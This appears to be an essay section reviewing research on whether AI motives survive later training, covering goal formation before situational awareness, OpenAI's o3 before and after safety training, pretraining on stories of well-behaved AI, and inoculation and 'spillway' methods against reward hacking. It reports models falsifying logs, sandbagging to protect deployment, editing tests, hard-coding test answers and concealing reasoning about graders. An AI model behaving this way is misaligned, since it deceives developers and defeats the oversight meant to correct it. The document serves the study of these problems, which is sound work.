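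In the discussion of the essay, she described an experiment that would make lasting honesty more plausible to her. Researchers would train a model to pursue red things, then spend some time rewarding it for pursuing blue ones. If the model kept pursuing red things, that would show that some training produces motives that persist despite incentives against them. She didn't expect people who doubted her argument to consider the test fair.

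### Whether goals form before the model understands its situation

A lasting motive could be good or bad, so it matters which motive a model has when it starts to understand its training. Carlsmith distinguishes goals that form before a model has situational awareness from those that form afterwards. If a bad goal forms first, there is a period in which the model pursues it openly, loses reward, and may be corrected by training. If the goal forms later, the model might start hiding it immediately. (Wheaton's ordering argument also relies on a period in which training can correct mistakes.)

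Developers might therefore use this period to train a model thoroughly on cases designed to expose bad goals. A model whose only goal is to pass its tests may edit the test file where developers can see it, if it is unaware that anyone is examining its goals. They can then penalise the edit before the model is aware enough to learn to hide the next one.

Carlsmith sees several obstacles. Developers may not think of every bad goal that fits their training tasks, and they may not know when a model becomes situationally aware. A capable model may be close to that point right after pretraining, as the evidence from base models suggests. Even a model that has good goals when it becomes situationally aware might form worse ones later, for example while reflecting on what it wants.

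If a model's early goals are good but imperfect, they probably don't earn the maximum reward, and by the time the model understands its situation, it has the knowledge it needs to aim at reward. Carlsmith considers the possibility that training then moves the model to whichever goal earns full reward and requires the smallest change. That could be reward itself, a corrected version of what the developers wanted, or a long-term goal that gives the model a reason to fake good behaviour.

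As a loose analogy, Carlsmith imagines freezing human technology at its current level and letting natural selection continue for a vastly longer time. The people who came to dominate might value genetic fitness for its own sake, or something close to it, such as having as many children as possible. Or they might pursue fitness to gain power for some other purpose. He has no clear view about which would happen.

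On this account, an early motive can influence the result even if later training changes it. A model that already tries to do what users ask may need only a slight change in its idea of what they want. It might end up like Mallen's assistant, which believes users want whatever earns reward.

### o3 before and after safety training

OpenAI trained o3 in the opposite order from Ngo's argument. The model came to reason more about graders during an RL run, and safety training came only afterwards. Comparing the late RL checkpoint with the released model therefore tests whether what o3 learned about graders survived the later safety training.

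OpenAI reports figures for three tests. The first checks whether the model falsely claims to have finished the impossible coding task. The second uses the log scenario, with developer instructions that push the model hard towards a goal, and checks whether it falsifies readings that exceed a limit. The third checks whether the model deliberately does badly, or sandbags, on the quiz where a high score would block its deployment.

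| Test | Metagaming, late RL checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late RL checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging questions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

On the coding task, the habit of reasoning about graders survived almost unchanged. OpenAI explains this by suggesting that metagaming also helps a model earn reward in safety training. A model that guesses wrongly about what a safety exercise rewards can adjust its guess, which may be easier than learning to reason from the user's interests or from the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave.

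The fall on log falsification has at least two possible explanations. The model almost stopped falsifying logs, and it may have come to care about reporting the readings honestly, in which case it would have little reason to consider who might be checking. Or it may have learned that graders punish falsified logs and stopped writing this down. In either case, it would report the true readings and say almost nothing about oversight, so neither percentage is enough to distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish them. It warns that directly penalising reasoning about oversight could teach a model to avoid detection.

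On the sandbagging questions, both metagaming and misaligned actions increased. OpenAI says the released model's bad behaviour there was at least partly motivated by the consequences for its deployment or abilities, and that it persisted when researchers varied the scenario in many ways. This counts against the idea that safety training only hides what RL taught, because here the model behaved worse after it. The comparison can't show which part of the training between the two versions was responsible.

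OpenAI has also seen the training order that matters more for Ngo's argument, in which safety training comes first. When it gave models further capabilities training after safety training, their reasoning about the reward process increased again. OpenAI did not study this in depth, but the result suggests that prior safety training doesn't stop a model from learning to think about reward. It doesn't show that the models became less obedient.

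Little of this reasoning appears in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's turns. These figures come from different models, so they are not comparable, and they exclude any reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

### Pretraining on stories of well-behaved AI

Developers can also try teaching good behaviour before anything else. Tice and colleagues, whose filtered model chose fewer misaligned actions, also tried adding text. They had other language models write almost 15 million documents, such as research papers, news articles and science fiction, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. They added the documents in which the AI chooses well to one model's training text, and those in which it chooses badly to another's. The added documents made up about 1%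 of each model's training text.

Before any post-training, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. On questions for which Tice and colleagues had written no documents, the rates were 6% and 40%. The stories of badly behaved AI had much less effect, raising the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set of questions and leaving it unchanged on the second.

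All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The early lesson still had an effect afterwards. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read the good stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

However, that later training did little to oppose what the models had learned from the stories. Its safety examples mostly dealt with misuse, such as toxic or dangerous requests, while the stories dealt with deception and the pursuit of power. It also didn't reward the models for acting badly. Even so, the model trained on the good stories became slightly worse during post-training. RL with a faulty grader would be a much harder test of whether early learning survives.

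Two other results cast doubt on whether early lessons simply persist. After post-training, the model that had read about badly behaved AI chose fewer misaligned actions than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier for post-training to target. They also found that adding the good stories only during the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit. Developers can therefore add the stories to an existing model, but the result also suggests that the content of the stories matters more than reading them early.

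### Asking for the hack, and giving the pressure somewhere to go

Inoculation prompting, which means openly asking for the reward hack during training, might also protect good behaviour learned earlier. If the model hacks because it was asked to, rewarding the hack may have less effect on what it does when nobody asks. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used such prompts in their 2025 study of reward hacking in production RL. One is a request to hack because this would help developers find weaknesses in their training environment. Another is an instruction to focus only on passing all the tests.

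*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* compares both prompts with another method, named after the channel that releases excess water from a dam. Before RL, researchers give a model a mild wish to score well on its current task, as well as the aim of doing what people intend. Faulty grading should then affect the wish for a score. After training, developers satisfy that wish by telling the model it will get full marks whatever it does, hoping that only the aim of doing what people intend still guides it.

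The researchers trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI with this pair of motives. They then trained it on 200 worked coding examples in which PRISM-4 has no guaranteed score and decides to hack. Next, they ran RL on 93 programming problems, each with one incorrect test. A correct program earned no reward, but the prompt listed all the tests, so the model could get full reward by writing the expected answers into its code. Finally, they gave the model ten held-out problems and told it that its score was guaranteed.

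| What the researchers did | Hacking on new problems after RL |
|---|---|
| Spillway documents and 200 examples | about 10% |
| Spillway documents without the examples | about 100% |
| Best general prompt asking for hacks | about 50% |
| Prompt naming the exact hack | about 0% |

The documents alone gave no protection. With the examples added, most of the intended restraint survived RL that rewarded only hacking. The comparison with inoculation prompting isn't fair, because the models given inoculation prompts received no special training before RL. The examples also contained the kind of hack that RL later rewarded. Developers who knew in advance which hack to expect could usually detect and penalise it, and the prompt that names the hack has the same limitation.

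The low rate may also mean that the model had less left to learn during RL. After the examples, it already hacked about 40% of the time when it had no guaranteed score and almost never when it did, so RL only had to raise the 40% to about 100%. Models that learned more hacking during RL generally hacked more afterwards as well, though the researchers picked out six of 95 runs that broke this pattern. If this explanation is right, the restraint lasted because RL changed the model less, and it might not survive a longer run that changed the model more.

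Chance affected the outcome too. In the runs without examples, models with different random seeds discovered hacking at very different times. With the prompt that asks for hacks to help developers, one of two runs with the same training setting stopped hacking on new problems altogether, and the researchers don't know why.

The model also hadn't learned the motives that the researchers intended. When it had no guaranteed score, it still hacked on simple problems with correct tests, although an honest solution would have earned full marks and helped the user. Every example without a guaranteed score had shown it hacking. The behavior that lasted through RL looks more like a habit of hacking when the prompt says the score isn't guaranteed than a wish to both score well and help.
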